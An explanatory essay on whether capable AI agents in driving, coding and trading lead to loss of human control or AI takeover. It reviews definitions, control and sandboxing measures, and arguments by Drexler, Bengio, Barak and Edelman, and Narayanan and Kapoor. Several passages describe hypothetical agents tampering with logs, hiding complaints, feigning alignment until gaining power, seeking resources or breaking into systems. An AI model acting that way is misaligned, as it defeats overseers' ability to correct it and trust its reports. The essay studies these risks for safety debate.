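# Whether useful AI agents in driving, coding and trading lead to loss of control or AI takeover

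## What useful agents, loss of control and takeover mean

An AI agent is an AI model that people have given a goal, a set of tools and a loop in which it acts, sees the result and acts again. By the end of 2026, companies were using agents to drive taxis, write software and trade in financial markets. Researchers have long disagreed about where this leads. Some think that systems good enough to do most paid work will eventually run society, either because they seize control or because people hand it over one job at a time. Others think an agent can be excellent at its job without gaining any say over society.

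The dispute over whether AI will take control from humans began before useful agents existed. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that it eventually would, as Veiga (2026) recounts in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press report. A warning from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prompted the report. He said in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards.

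Much of the disagreement is about what words mean. People use "loss of control" both for a chatbot that ignores an instruction and for the end of human government, and they easily confuse "useful" with "powerful".

### How an agent works

A chatbot responds to text with text, and a person decides what to do with it. Engineers turn the same model into an agent by adding software called scaffolding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes scaffolding as the tools (memory, a computer interface, a web browser) and the code that connects them to the model.

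Suppose a coding agent is told to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The scaffolding gives the model this instruction and a list of commands it may issue. The model outputs a command, such as one to open a file. The scaffolding runs the command and gives the model the file's contents. The model then outputs an edit, followed by a command to run the tests. The tests fail in a new way, and the scaffolding passes the error message back to the model for the next round. The loop ends when the model outputs a final report, when it reaches a limit on time or money, or when somebody stops it. The loop can run without a person involved between steps, although a developer can make the scaffolding ask permission before it runs certain commands. Much of an agent's value comes from working without a person at each step, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that this also means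 a failure can do harm before anyone has a chance to intervene.

A robotaxi runs the same loop many times a second, using cameras to observe its surroundings and steering and brakes to act. A trading agent reads prices, places an order, checks whether it was filled, and reads the prices again.

| | Robotaxi | Coding agent | Trading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Carry a passenger safely to an address | Fix a fault or build a feature that passes tests and review | Earn a return within limits on risk |
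| Permitted actions | Steer, brake, signal, pull over, ask remote staff for help | Read and edit files, run commands, propose changes | Place, change and cancel orders |
| Access | One car's controls and sensors, maps, a link to the operator | A store of code and a command line; sometimes the internet, passwords and live systems | A funded account, market data, a line to a broker or exchange |
| Length of task | Minutes to an hour or so | Minutes to days | Moments for one order, months for a whole mandate |
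| Who can stop it | Passenger, operator, police, regulator | Developer, employer, the company that runs the model | The firm's risk staff, broker, exchange, regulator |

The limits of the coding agent's access are the hardest to define, because nearly everything else runs on code, including the driving and trading agents. Its tasks are also growing fastest. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a November 2026 model, describes engineering work that runs for days and a lead agent that coordinates more than a thousand subagents.

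The goal in the table is the one people have in mind, but an agent may have learned a different one. The economists Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain why in *An Economy of AI Agents*. Developers shape an agent by rewarding some outputs over others, but nobody can write a reward that covers every circumstance, just as nobody can write such a contract. So although agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Researchers call an agent misaligned when it pursues aims that differ from those its developers or users intend. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

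### How useful agents had become

An agent's usefulness is how well it does work that people would pay for. The most direct measure of this is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which uses 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers who had already sold the work to a client. The projects include game development, product design, architecture and data analysis. Each consists of a written brief, the files the freelancer started from and the finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some had taken more than 100 hours.

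The agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Human evaluators compare that version with the freelancer's. They pass it if it meets the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By the summer of 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about double the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

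Mazeika and colleagues left out of the index physical work, work that takes time to judge, projects that need contact with other people, and back-end programming, which evaluators could not easily inspect on a web page. The index therefore does not cover driving, a year of trading, or a fair part of what coding agents do. Brand and Burnham (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, add in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that agents could take over whole professions. Their colleague Hong (2026) gives some evidence for this in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* When Epoch gave those two models and four others tasks from its own office, none of the six met its standard for an employee.

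An agent can complete two in five commissioned projects and still be unable to hold a job. But for every project in the index, a person writes the brief and checks the result, so the scores don't measure how agents perform without a human brief or review.

### Losing control, and to whom

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Other definitions are looser. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation group Apollo Research, note in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that control could still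 be regained under the European definition. They also quote a bill before the US Senate that would count a system merely behaving contrary to its instructions. That definition is too broad to be much use, because it would include a coding agent that edits the wrong file.

This question is better served by the stricter sense of loss of control, in which people cannot direct, correct or stop AI systems, or can do so only by accepting extreme losses. A robotaxi that freezes at a junction has failed at its job, but its operator can still send someone to move it, so nobody has lost control of it in this sense.

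People can also lose control of AI gradually. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), sets out a six-level warning scale based on seven signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. At Level 0, nobody has observed any of the signs. At Level 1, they appear only in research and controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign. At Level 3, incidents form a consistent pattern across deployments, or one system shows two or more signs together. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, concealment, measurable harm and behaviour that actively undermines safety mechanisms. At Level 5, controls have broken down, corrections do not work, and people are suffering large-scale harm.

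Only the top level of this scale is loss of control in the strict sense. The lower levels are warnings. In August 2026, IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed that summer's incidents, in which agents broke into outside computer systems, at Level 2. The grading involves some judgement, because IST found three of the signs together in one of those incidents, which seems to fit Level 3 at least if the scale is read literally.

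Takeover means that AI systems gain decisive power over society against the will of the people in it. Every takeover is a loss of control, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. For example, people would lose control this way if thousands of trading agents reacted to one another until no exchange could set a price that anybody trusted.

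In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, people lose influence over their institutions step by step as AI does the work those institutions need, without any system revolting. IST distinguishes losing control *of* AI from losing control *to* it, and illustrates both from Soviet history. Citizens gradually ceded property and speech to the party, and the party's apparatus came to exist mainly to sustain itself, which no participant had chosen or could fully control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the AI version passive loss of control and sets it aside in its main discussion. Stix and colleagues also leave human disempowerment out of scope, so the two works' use of the term "loss of control" covers only part of the dispute.

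### Capability and power

Capability is what an agent can do if it has access and time. Power is its actual ability to change the world, which also depends on access, resources and people's consent.

An agent's capability is different from its power. Suppose a trading agent forecasts prices better than any human, but its owner has given it a $10,000 account with a daily loss limit, and the broker will close the account after one phone call. The agent has about as much power as a hobbyist trader. A simple program that trades for a huge pension fund by a fixed rule has almost none of this capability, but its trades move markets.

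For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats an agent's surroundings separately from its skills. It considers how critical the systems around the agent are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. Stix and colleagues make much the same distinction and recommend least privilege, the security rule that a person or program gets only the access needed for its task.

A capable system that lacks power can gain it, though. The brilliant forecaster may turn $10,000 into much more. Stix and colleagues also accept that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access. One real disagreement between the two sides is over how much power a system can gain through its capabilities, and how quickly.

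### Three things "implies" can mean

Someone who says that highly useful agents imply AI control of society might mean that such control follows logically from the agents' usefulness. They might mean that usefulness makes loss of control likely, given how companies train agents and what they gain by deploying them. Or they might mean only that the skills that make an agent useful would also help it take control if it turned against people.

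Hardly anyone in the dispute claims that useful agents logically entail loss of control or takeover, since a single robotaxi that drives perfectly and governs nobody is a counterexample. The claim fails even if "useful" means able to do every kind of work. An agent that could do any job, including a general's or a finance minister's, would still hold no office until somebody appointed it or it took one. Yet critics often attack the claim in this form, perhaps because it is so easy to refute.

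People who worry about loss of control or takeover mostly claim that it is likely under certain conditions. Amodei's warning, for example, was conditional. Stix and colleagues argue that economic and strategic pressure will lead companies and governments to put more capable systems into higher-stakes settings with wider permissions, until only a trigger is needed for loss of control. That trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so on their account even perfectly aligned agents would leave some danger. Other arguments for likelihood start from the agents' own goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. This comes closest to a logical argument, but it still needs premises about what sort of goals training produces, and those premises don't follow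 from the agents' usefulness alone.

The claim about means has the widest support. The plainest example, from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that systems that write working code also help people create malware. People who trust institutions can accept this claim and still deny that skill brings power, since courts, banks and armies would have to cooperate. People who favour bounded agents, whose task, time, access and resources people limit in advance, can also accept it, but they deny that useful work requires more open-ended agents.

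The same report lists three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment that gives the opportunity. Based on evidence published before December 2025, it judged that the systems of the time were not capable enough. Many of the skills that make an agent useful add to that capability. Useful agents also get more opportunity, because people give them more to do. It is much harder to say whether becoming more useful makes an agent more inclined to act against the people it works for, and a large part of the case for expecting a takeover depends on the answer.

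## The case that useful work needs only bounded agents

Whether more useful agents would be more inclined to act against people depends partly on the kind of agent the work requires. A bounded agent has no goal left once its job is done. If bounded agents can do nearly all the work that people would pay for, AI could become very useful without anyone building a system with a reason to seize control.

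The idea began in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could build AI tools, which don't act, instead of agents. A map program, for example, works out a route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. People have since shown that they will also pay for AI that drives the car, so most later versions of the argument let AI act but limit its goals.

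### General ability without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, started from the way companies produce AI. He pointed out that research and development turns out separate products, each performing a task such as translating text or recognising speech. As AI improves, it takes over more of the steps in that process. Designing better AI also consists of tasks that people do, so AI will eventually take over those too. This produces the runaway improvement that worried researchers, who had mostly pictured one rational agent that rewrites itself, becomes more intelligent and pursues goals in the world. In Drexler's account, the improvement happens across a whole development process, and no single agent has to improve itself.

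Drexler called the end point "comprehensive AI services". One of the services develops new ones, so the collection can grow to cover any task, making it as general as a single all-purpose agent. He thought such an agent would add little that anyone would pay for.

His first reason for thinking services are safer is that developers can separate learning from doing. A person learns and acts with the same brain, but a developer can train a system, freeze it and then release it. Self-driving cars, for example, can send data from millions of miles of driving a day to a central developer, so no car has to modify itself on the road.

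An AI system can also have broad knowledge without broad goals. A translation system might translate better if it had deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, but its task would still end once it had translated the text. *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex post assessing Drexler's report, describes a hypothetical future Google Translate that handles complicated multilingual puns and is still just a translation app. Improving the system doesn't lead it to act beyond this task either, because developers who optimise for quality and low cost push it to spend all its computation on the text.

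Drexler reads the instrumental convergence thesis as applying to goals with no fixed scope or end date. An agent that must finish a bridge design by Friday on a fixed budget gains little by securing its own survival until next year. Many people who fear takeover also believe that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, which would mean that even a very intelligent agent could have a goal that ends on Friday.

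Drexler listed many ways this could go wrong. Services that can build anything can build a dangerous agent, and he thought somebody probably would build one unless others actively prevented it. Linked services might start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. He admitted there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he singled out agents that maximise money as a particularly difficult case. A trading agent with a mandate, a loss limit and an end date is a service in his sense, but the same model could also run the kind of agent that worried him, one instructed to make as much money as possible for as long as possible.

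### Why AI might lack a drive to survive

Drexler restated his case in 2025, when companies were already selling agents. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, he argues that people expect intelligent things to protect themselves because the only ones they have known are animals. Those that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so animals' mental abilities all evolved to serve survival. Training, by contrast, adjusts a model's parameters to improve its performance on tasks and does not score the model on its own persistence. He compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing, often making them less fit for life in the wild.

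Drexler accepts that AI systems can still develop self-preserving behaviour. Language models learn from text by people who want to live and who often seek power, and they can reproduce those patterns when the context calls for them. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for the results of its actions, can also produce this behaviour, as can commercial pressure. Drexler calls these risks contingent, meaning they come from particular designs and conditions that people can change. He worries more about systems that become so good at pleasing people that they damage people's judgement, as social media feeds have.

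He has since conceded that the essay's title leaves out important qualifiers. The comparison with evolution removes a bad reason to expect a survival drive, but training on long and varied work might still produce one in another way, which experiments would have to test.

Around the end of 2025, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler described how bounded agents could handle very large projects. Competing models draft plans, and people choose a plan while other AI systems point out problems. Specialised systems with fixed authority and resources then carry out parts of the plan, while monitors report on progress so that people can revise the plan. He says human institutions already work this way and have sent spacecraft to the Moon although nobody involved understood the whole project. It would be hard for the systems to conspire because they would be competing with, criticising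 and monitoring one another.

A commenter on *The Open Agency Model*, an earlier post by Drexler on the same design, objected that a system can defend its goals even if none of its parts does. Corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies, for example, are notoriously hard to redirect. The objection seems right, so someone would have to check each design separately. A system that waits for people to compare plans will also react more slowly than a single agent that plans and acts by itself, and a customer in a hurry may prefer the agent. The products of 2026 follow Drexler's design only in part. The thousand subagents that Anthropic advertises divide a job into pieces, but a lead agent coordinates them, whereas in Drexler's design people choose the plan.

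### Tools that lose to agents

In February 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues revived the idea of AI that doesn't act, proposing what they called a Scientist AI. They accepted that highly capable agents could escape human control and do catastrophic harm, and they thought current training methods were leading there. But they argued that people don't need agents to get most of AI's benefits.

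The proposed Scientist AI has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data and estimates how probable each one is. The other uses those theories to answer questions, such as how likely a compound is to be toxic, and reports its uncertainty. Neither part has a goal in the world that a false answer would advance. Researchers could use the system to speed up science, including research on AI safety. It could also serve as a guardrail for other agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and separate software would block the action if the estimate is too high.

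The guardrail is probably the more practical use, but it assumes that companies will keep building agents. In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen explained why they would, in an essay against the hope that AI could remain a tool. One reason is that having a person approve every step takes time and money, so a firm whose AI only recommends trades will lose to a rival whose AI places them. The other is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem, while a pure tool can use only what it is given. Branwen concluded that tools would be slower and less capable than agents, so anyone who used only tools would fall behind.

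Branwen's prediction that AIs that act would outcompete AIs that only advise has held up well, most clearly in coding. Customers have moved from assistants that suggest lines of code, but can't find out whether they work, to agents that run the tests and read the error messages. But Branwen's argument is about the advantages of taking actions, and bounded agents take actions too. It would count against the bounded-agent case only if agents with long-term goals outcompeted agents without them.

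### The AI engineer and the AI chief executive

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (November 2022), Ben Edelman and Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who now also works at OpenAI, divide goals by how people can judge the results. Producing software, a bridge design or a choice of shares for the coming week is a short-term goal, because people can assess the result on its own merits. A strategy to raise a company's value over ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess it with confidence before the company has carried it out. Driving a car and executing trades count as short-term, so the short-term category is much wider than Karnofsky's category of tools.

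They then identify two hypotheses that must both hold for people to lose control. The first is that someone will build a powerful AI with long-term goals, which they grant for the sake of argument. The second is that in several key domains *only* AI with long-term goals will be powerful. The second matters because a rogue AI would face people equipped with the best short-term AI of the time, including systems that find security holes and systems that write provably secure software. So they consider a contest between people aided by short-term AI and an AI with long-term goals, which may also have short-term AI to help it.

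Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, and one run entirely by AI. If an adviser recommends selling a product at a loss to gain market share, the human chief executive can understand the reason and later check whether market share rose. Barak and Edelman argue that an AI chief executive would be worth having only if it could find strategies that no adviser could explain. They compare these to a queen sacrifice in chess that is justified only by an enormous tree of possible replies. The board would have to follow such a strategy blindly for years before it paid off.

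They doubt that strategies like this exist in business or politics. Forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach, until the best model does no better than a rule of thumb. A weather model can easily beat simple methods for tomorrow but has little advantage over them for a date far enough away. They expect the same pattern in economies and wars, where many people react to one another. If so, extra intelligence helps most when planning a moderate distance ahead, and an AI engineer will be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

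One objection to this step was that wealth and technology can grow for centuries, unlike weather, which keeps returning to an average. An agent that gathers both wealth and technology doesn't need to predict the state of the world in 2050 to be better off in it. Barak answered that simple rules capture the predictable part of the future, such as steady growth, well. That is a fair point about forecasting, but an agent that follows the simple rule "acquire more resources" could still become very powerful if it applied superior engineering to that rule.

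The second, more fundamental objection is that if brilliant long-term plans are impossible, an AI that wanted control would use a crude plan and rely on being better at the individual steps, such as breaking into computers. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be superhuman at such steps. They reply that people would have equally good short-term AI on their side, so the outcome would depend on who had more of it and how carefully they used it. There are now experimental results on the separate question of how much skill at forecasting and persuasion would improve an agent's chances of gaining control.

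### What the Swedish scores can show

Barak and Edelman support their view of leadership with data that the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues assembled from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. The figures below are average scores for men in each occupation, on a scale that appears to have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
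|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |

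Chief executives of large companies earn about three times as much as doctors but have lower cognitive test scores. Leaders clearly don't come from the top 0.1% of people at processing information quickly (about three standard deviations above the mean), as Barak and Edelman say they would if that skill were the key to leadership.

But neither do doctors, and Barak and Edelman count medicine among the fields where cognitive skill matters more. By the same test, intelligence would be unimportant in every occupation in the table. The average intelligence in any job falls when employers also select for something else, such as charisma, family connections or a willingness to work 80 hours a week, even if every extra point of intelligence helps.

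Within the one occupation that the table divides by company size, the pattern goes against their conclusion. Chief executives of larger companies have higher scores and higher pay. A study of chief executives in the same Swedish data found that ability also rose with a company's assets, although the effect was not very large. So the table shows that Swedes don't choose leaders mainly by test scores. It provides almost no evidence about a system that reads all of a company's correspondence every morning, because the sample included no such system.

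### How short tasks could produce long-term goals

Even if long-term planning brings no advantage, an agent might acquire long-term goals by accident. Barak and Edelman think this unlikely because a trained system by default maximises whatever its developers trained it on. Suppose developers train a coding AI by rewarding it whenever its code passes a set of tests, and in real use the AI also writes the tests. It could write one faulty test, accept a low reward now and collect easy rewards on every later task. Barak and Edelman expect it not to, because training rewarded each task separately rather than the total across tasks.

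People who make this case cite GPT-3, an early language model trained to predict the next word. If GPT-3 maximised its prediction score over a whole passage, it could write "blah" endlessly. The first few repetitions would be bad predictions, but after ten or so, the next "blah" would be nearly certain. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training rewarded only predicting the next word of text that people had written.

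When Barak and Edelman posted the essay on a forum for AI safety researchers, the most substantial reply accepted much of it but described two ways long-term goals could still arise. In the first, a business can check its coding AI's work by reading the code and judging whether it looks right, or by running it and seeing what happens. Running it is far more informative, so companies will tend to reward results. But this also rewards an AI for making the results look good, for example by tampering with logs or hiding complaints from users.

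If the company discovers the tampering months later and trains against it, some systems will learn not to tamper. But others may learn to care about what people will find out months from now, which would unintentionally lengthen their time horizon. In the commenter's example, 95% of systems have short-term goals and take every chance to tamper, while 5% have long-term goals and behave well for now. A company that discards the tamperers will keep the 5%. The commenter's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem under current methods.

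The second mechanism needs no tampering. If a model picks up a long-term goal during training and understands that bad results would lead developers to change that goal, it has a reason to do every short task well. A huge variety of long-term goals would give it this reason, while only a narrow set of short-term goals, roughly "do well on this task", leads to equally good work. Developers who look only at the work can't tell the two cases apart, so their rewards don't favor the short-term goal. The commenter gave perhaps a 25% chance that this becomes a serious problem soon enough to matter and resists simple fixes.

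The commenter acknowledged that counting the goals that would lead to good behaviour doesn't settle which one training will find. Training starts from a particular model and changes it in small steps, and "do this task" may be much easier to learn than a secret plan. Edelman replied that the second hypothesis requires deception to emerge with extreme consistency, because people need only some powerful systems that aren't deceptive. The commenter agreed that inconsistent deception would leave people much better off, but pointed out that they might be unable to tell which systems were deceptive.

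Edelman and another participant also disagreed about who would be harmed by the failures. Edelman thought that using a misaligned AI would be like employing a dishonest accountant, which companies take some trouble to avoid. The other participant thought it would be more like pollution. Companies would train away each visible failure, the systems would learn to look aligned, and society would suffer the harm when the failures became too large to hide. Edelman's comparison works for harms that the employer notices, but it works badly for deception, which by definition the employer hasn't noticed.

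### The 2022 premises in 2026

Some of Barak and Edelman's assumptions are out of date. They wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings, and that the most exciting progress came from other methods. Since 2024, the leading companies have used reinforcement learning heavily to train models that reason at length and agents that write software.

Barak and Edelman's explanation of why training agents over many steps should be difficult is still useful. If each step has a probability *p* of leading to a dead end, the chance that an agent gets through *H* steps and earns a reward is (1 − *p*)^*H*. When *p* is 1%, an agent succeeds in 37% of runs of 100 steps but only about one in 23,000 runs of 1,000 steps, which leaves almost nothing for training to reinforce. They noted that chess avoids much of this problem because a program can return to an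 earlier position and try another move. Software developers can do the same by copying a computer's state, letting an agent try a repair a thousand times from that starting point, and scoring each attempt with tests. Agents can also notice and undo many of their mistakes, which lowers *p*. But a company can't rerun its last ten years to train an AI chief executive, so the obstacle remains for the long-term goals Barak and Edelman had in mind.

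They also argued that the training objective would matter more than anything an AI learned on the job. A worker who reads ten pages a day takes in about two million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, while a model trains on a trillion or more. The worker would need half a million years to read a trillion (the essay says five million years, apparently by mistake). The comparison still supports their argument, but the objective has changed. Much of the training now rewards the result of a whole task instead of the prediction of the next word, and the tasks are getting longer.

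Progress has also blurred their central distinction between short-term and long-term goals. In 2022, tasks that people could grade were usually short. An agent that works on software for days and coordinates many other agents has a short-term goal by their first test, because people can inspect the finished program, but it needs some of the planning they associated with long-term goals. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, from July 2026, Barak discusses the OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. A summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages, and he accepts that the model can plainly conceive and execute long-term plans.

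Their second hypothesis has held up better, since nobody has shown that AI needs long-term goals of its own to be useful. The models that failed Epoch AI's standard for an employee were also among the best at self-contained projects. This is consistent with AI being better at work that people can grade than at holding a job, but the ability to hold a job may just take longer to develop.

Barak now argues mainly from how models fail. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he wrote that researchers were not seeing very significant scheming or collusion. He called this perhaps the best news in AI safety so far, because it lets people use models to monitor other models. By July he was calling the pattern "bounded misalignment". A model given task X may cheat at X, or pursue X so eagerly that it breaks rules any user would have wanted kept, but it generally doesn't pretend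 to do X while working towards an unrelated goal Z. If that holds, a monitor and the agent it watches have no shared Z to conspire over, and adding more monitors catches more failures.

Barak presents this as an informal impression, without defining the term precisely or defending the claim at length. He says that scheming could still emerge in more capable models, and that testing for it will get harder as models become more aware of their situation. He also thinks bounded misalignment could do extreme harm where the stakes are high, above all when AI helps build its own successors. In that case, he expects misalignment to either grow or shrink from one version to the next. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, but he doesn't regard that as settled.

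The case for bounded agents has changed since 2022. Barak and Edelman argued partly that AI would gain little from long-term planning, but Barak has since granted that models can plan. The remaining claim is that models use this ability for the tasks people give them. That is a weaker kind of safety, because further training could change what they use it for.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak argues that the harm an unaligned AI can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons, but today it is a poor and isolated state. He writes that a superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed if it were the only one, but people could survive it if aligned systems had more computing power. Governments and companies would have to direct that computing power to safety, and in March 2026 Barak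 judged that society was not ready for AI and showed no signs of getting ready.

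## The case that institutions keep power out of the agents' hands

The case for bounded agents depends on what goals AI systems have. But Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor think people can keep control even if some systems have bad goals, because companies, regulators and courts decide what AI is allowed to do. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society gradually while people stayed in charge.

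The idea's proponents present it as a description of current AI, a forecast and a recommendation, which makes it hard to test. If a company gives its agents more authority than is wise, the forecast is wrong, but the case for the recommendation is stronger.

### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate about superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any person, should focus on power instead of intelligence. The title of an interview with Narayanan on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), summarizes this view. People today have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another of those tools, so, like Barak and Edelman, they compare a future AI system with people who also use AI.

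Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps to loss of control. Growing capability gives AI systems more power, and that power then leads to loss of control. Researchers who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can block the first step, so they work on alignment, which would stop powerful systems from acting against people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they want to block the first step by keeping capability from turning into power.

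In September 2025 they restated the argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that benefits and harms arise when somebody deploys AI, not when a company develops it. Between the two, a business has to build a product, customers have to change how they work, and a regulator may have to give permission. At each stage somebody can refuse or impose conditions. Many limits on an AI system's power are therefore outside the system, and it can't remove them by improving its own design. A model that became ten times better at inventing drugs would still need patients for clinical trials and a regulator's approval.

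Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to the thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do so. They reply that nobody would give a system control of important resources before it had done well with less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and its maker would redesign it. A system that takes instructions too literally would fail long before it could do much damage.

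This works well against clumsy systems but less well against deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well until it has enough power to stop doing so. Such a system would pass the early tests and gain more authority. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to look for signs of it. But as in the tampering example, a company that keeps whatever passes its tests may be keeping deceptive systems that are waiting for more power.

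The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate analysis. Although this limit is reasonable for an essay about commerce, it leaves a large gap in the argument about power, because armies can coerce people more than any other institution can.

### Control without alignment

Alignment means that an agent doesn't try to do harm, and control means that it couldn't do much harm even if it tried. Narayanan and Kapoor support research on alignment, but they don't think safety should depend on it.

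One argument for relying on institutions concerns deliberate misuse. Suppose a criminal asks a model to write a persuasive email to an employee of a large company. Nothing in the request shows whether the email is marketing or part of a fraud, because the rest of the plan exists only in the criminal's software. Training the model to refuse such requests would also block honest users. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training protect the employee regardless of who wrote the message, so they would also give some protection if a misaligned AI sent it for its own purposes.

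They are equally doubtful about having a person approve everything an AI does. Like Branwen, they think a less careful competitor would win, unless the reviewer approved actions without really checking them. But there are many options between trusting an AI completely and approving its every action. Auditors can test a system before release and again at intervals. Monitoring software can alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly, and a circuit breaker can stop it at a preset limit. Engineers can make its actions reversible, or have a simpler and more reliable AI oversee a more capable one. In nuclear power stations, narrow automatic tools handle reactions too fast for people, while human operators control the whole plant.

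Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work, much as factory workers came to spend part of their time monitoring machines. In the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, they wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and requires no scientific breakthrough. The techniques they list all exist, but someone has to pay for each one, install it and keep it switched on. In 2025 they largely trusted market forces and regulation to ensure that this happens.

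### Supervising agents that nobody fully trusts

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made a more practical version of the argument in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, 2025). People constantly delegate work to others who might pursue their own interests, and organisations have developed many ways to limit the damage. Lee thinks most of these will work on AI agents, some of them better than they work on people.

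Lee had been testing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on his own computer. It asked for permission before running commands that could do harm. He often didn't understand what a command was for and soon tired of the requests, so he gave blanket approval to many common commands.

A more useful safeguard, he found, was that Claude Code could open only the files in the folder where he had set it to work. It couldn't read his email or change his system files, so he could safely let it edit without asking. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules applied the same idea more strictly by running each copy of the agent on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud. The user waited for the result and, if it was bad, deleted that copy and tried again.

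This is least privilege applied to a coding agent. Employers can't apply the rule very strictly to people, because their tasks change during the week and a worker who lacks the right key has to stop and ask for it. But a company can create a new copy of an agent for each task and give it only the files the task requires. Lee says that in most cases these files needn't include any real customer data.

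The finished code still has to leave the sandbox (the closed environment where the agent works). Many companies already have procedures for catching programmers' mistakes at this point, and none of them depends on whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Software records every change so that engineers can undo it, and automated tests check the new version. An experienced developer reads the change and can reject it. The company may then release it to 1% of users and watch for problems before releasing it to everyone.

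### A factory designed in minutes and built over months

Lee sees the same sequence of proposal, review and execution in most high-stakes decisions. Even if an AI agent can produce a perfect blueprint for a factory in five minutes a few years from now, building the factory will still take months or years. A week or even a month of review would therefore make little difference to the opening date, and it may lead to design improvements that remain useful for years.

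Lee expects human review to remain useful however intelligent the agent becomes. When the chief executive sees the blueprint, she may realise she left an important aim out of her instructions. A contractor or local official may have learned something in a private conversation that the agent doesn't know. These people contribute facts and preferences the agent didn't have, so they don't have to be better designers than it is.

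That part of the argument is convincing, but the part about timing applies to fewer cases. Review adds relatively little time in the factory example because construction is slow. When an agent updates a website or places an order on an exchange, execution takes no longer than the proposal, and a month of review would defeat the purpose of using the agent. Lee says that execution almost always happens at the speed of the physical world, but the coding agents he begins with are an exception. He also doubts that competition will make banks or hospitals abandon human review, but others disagree.

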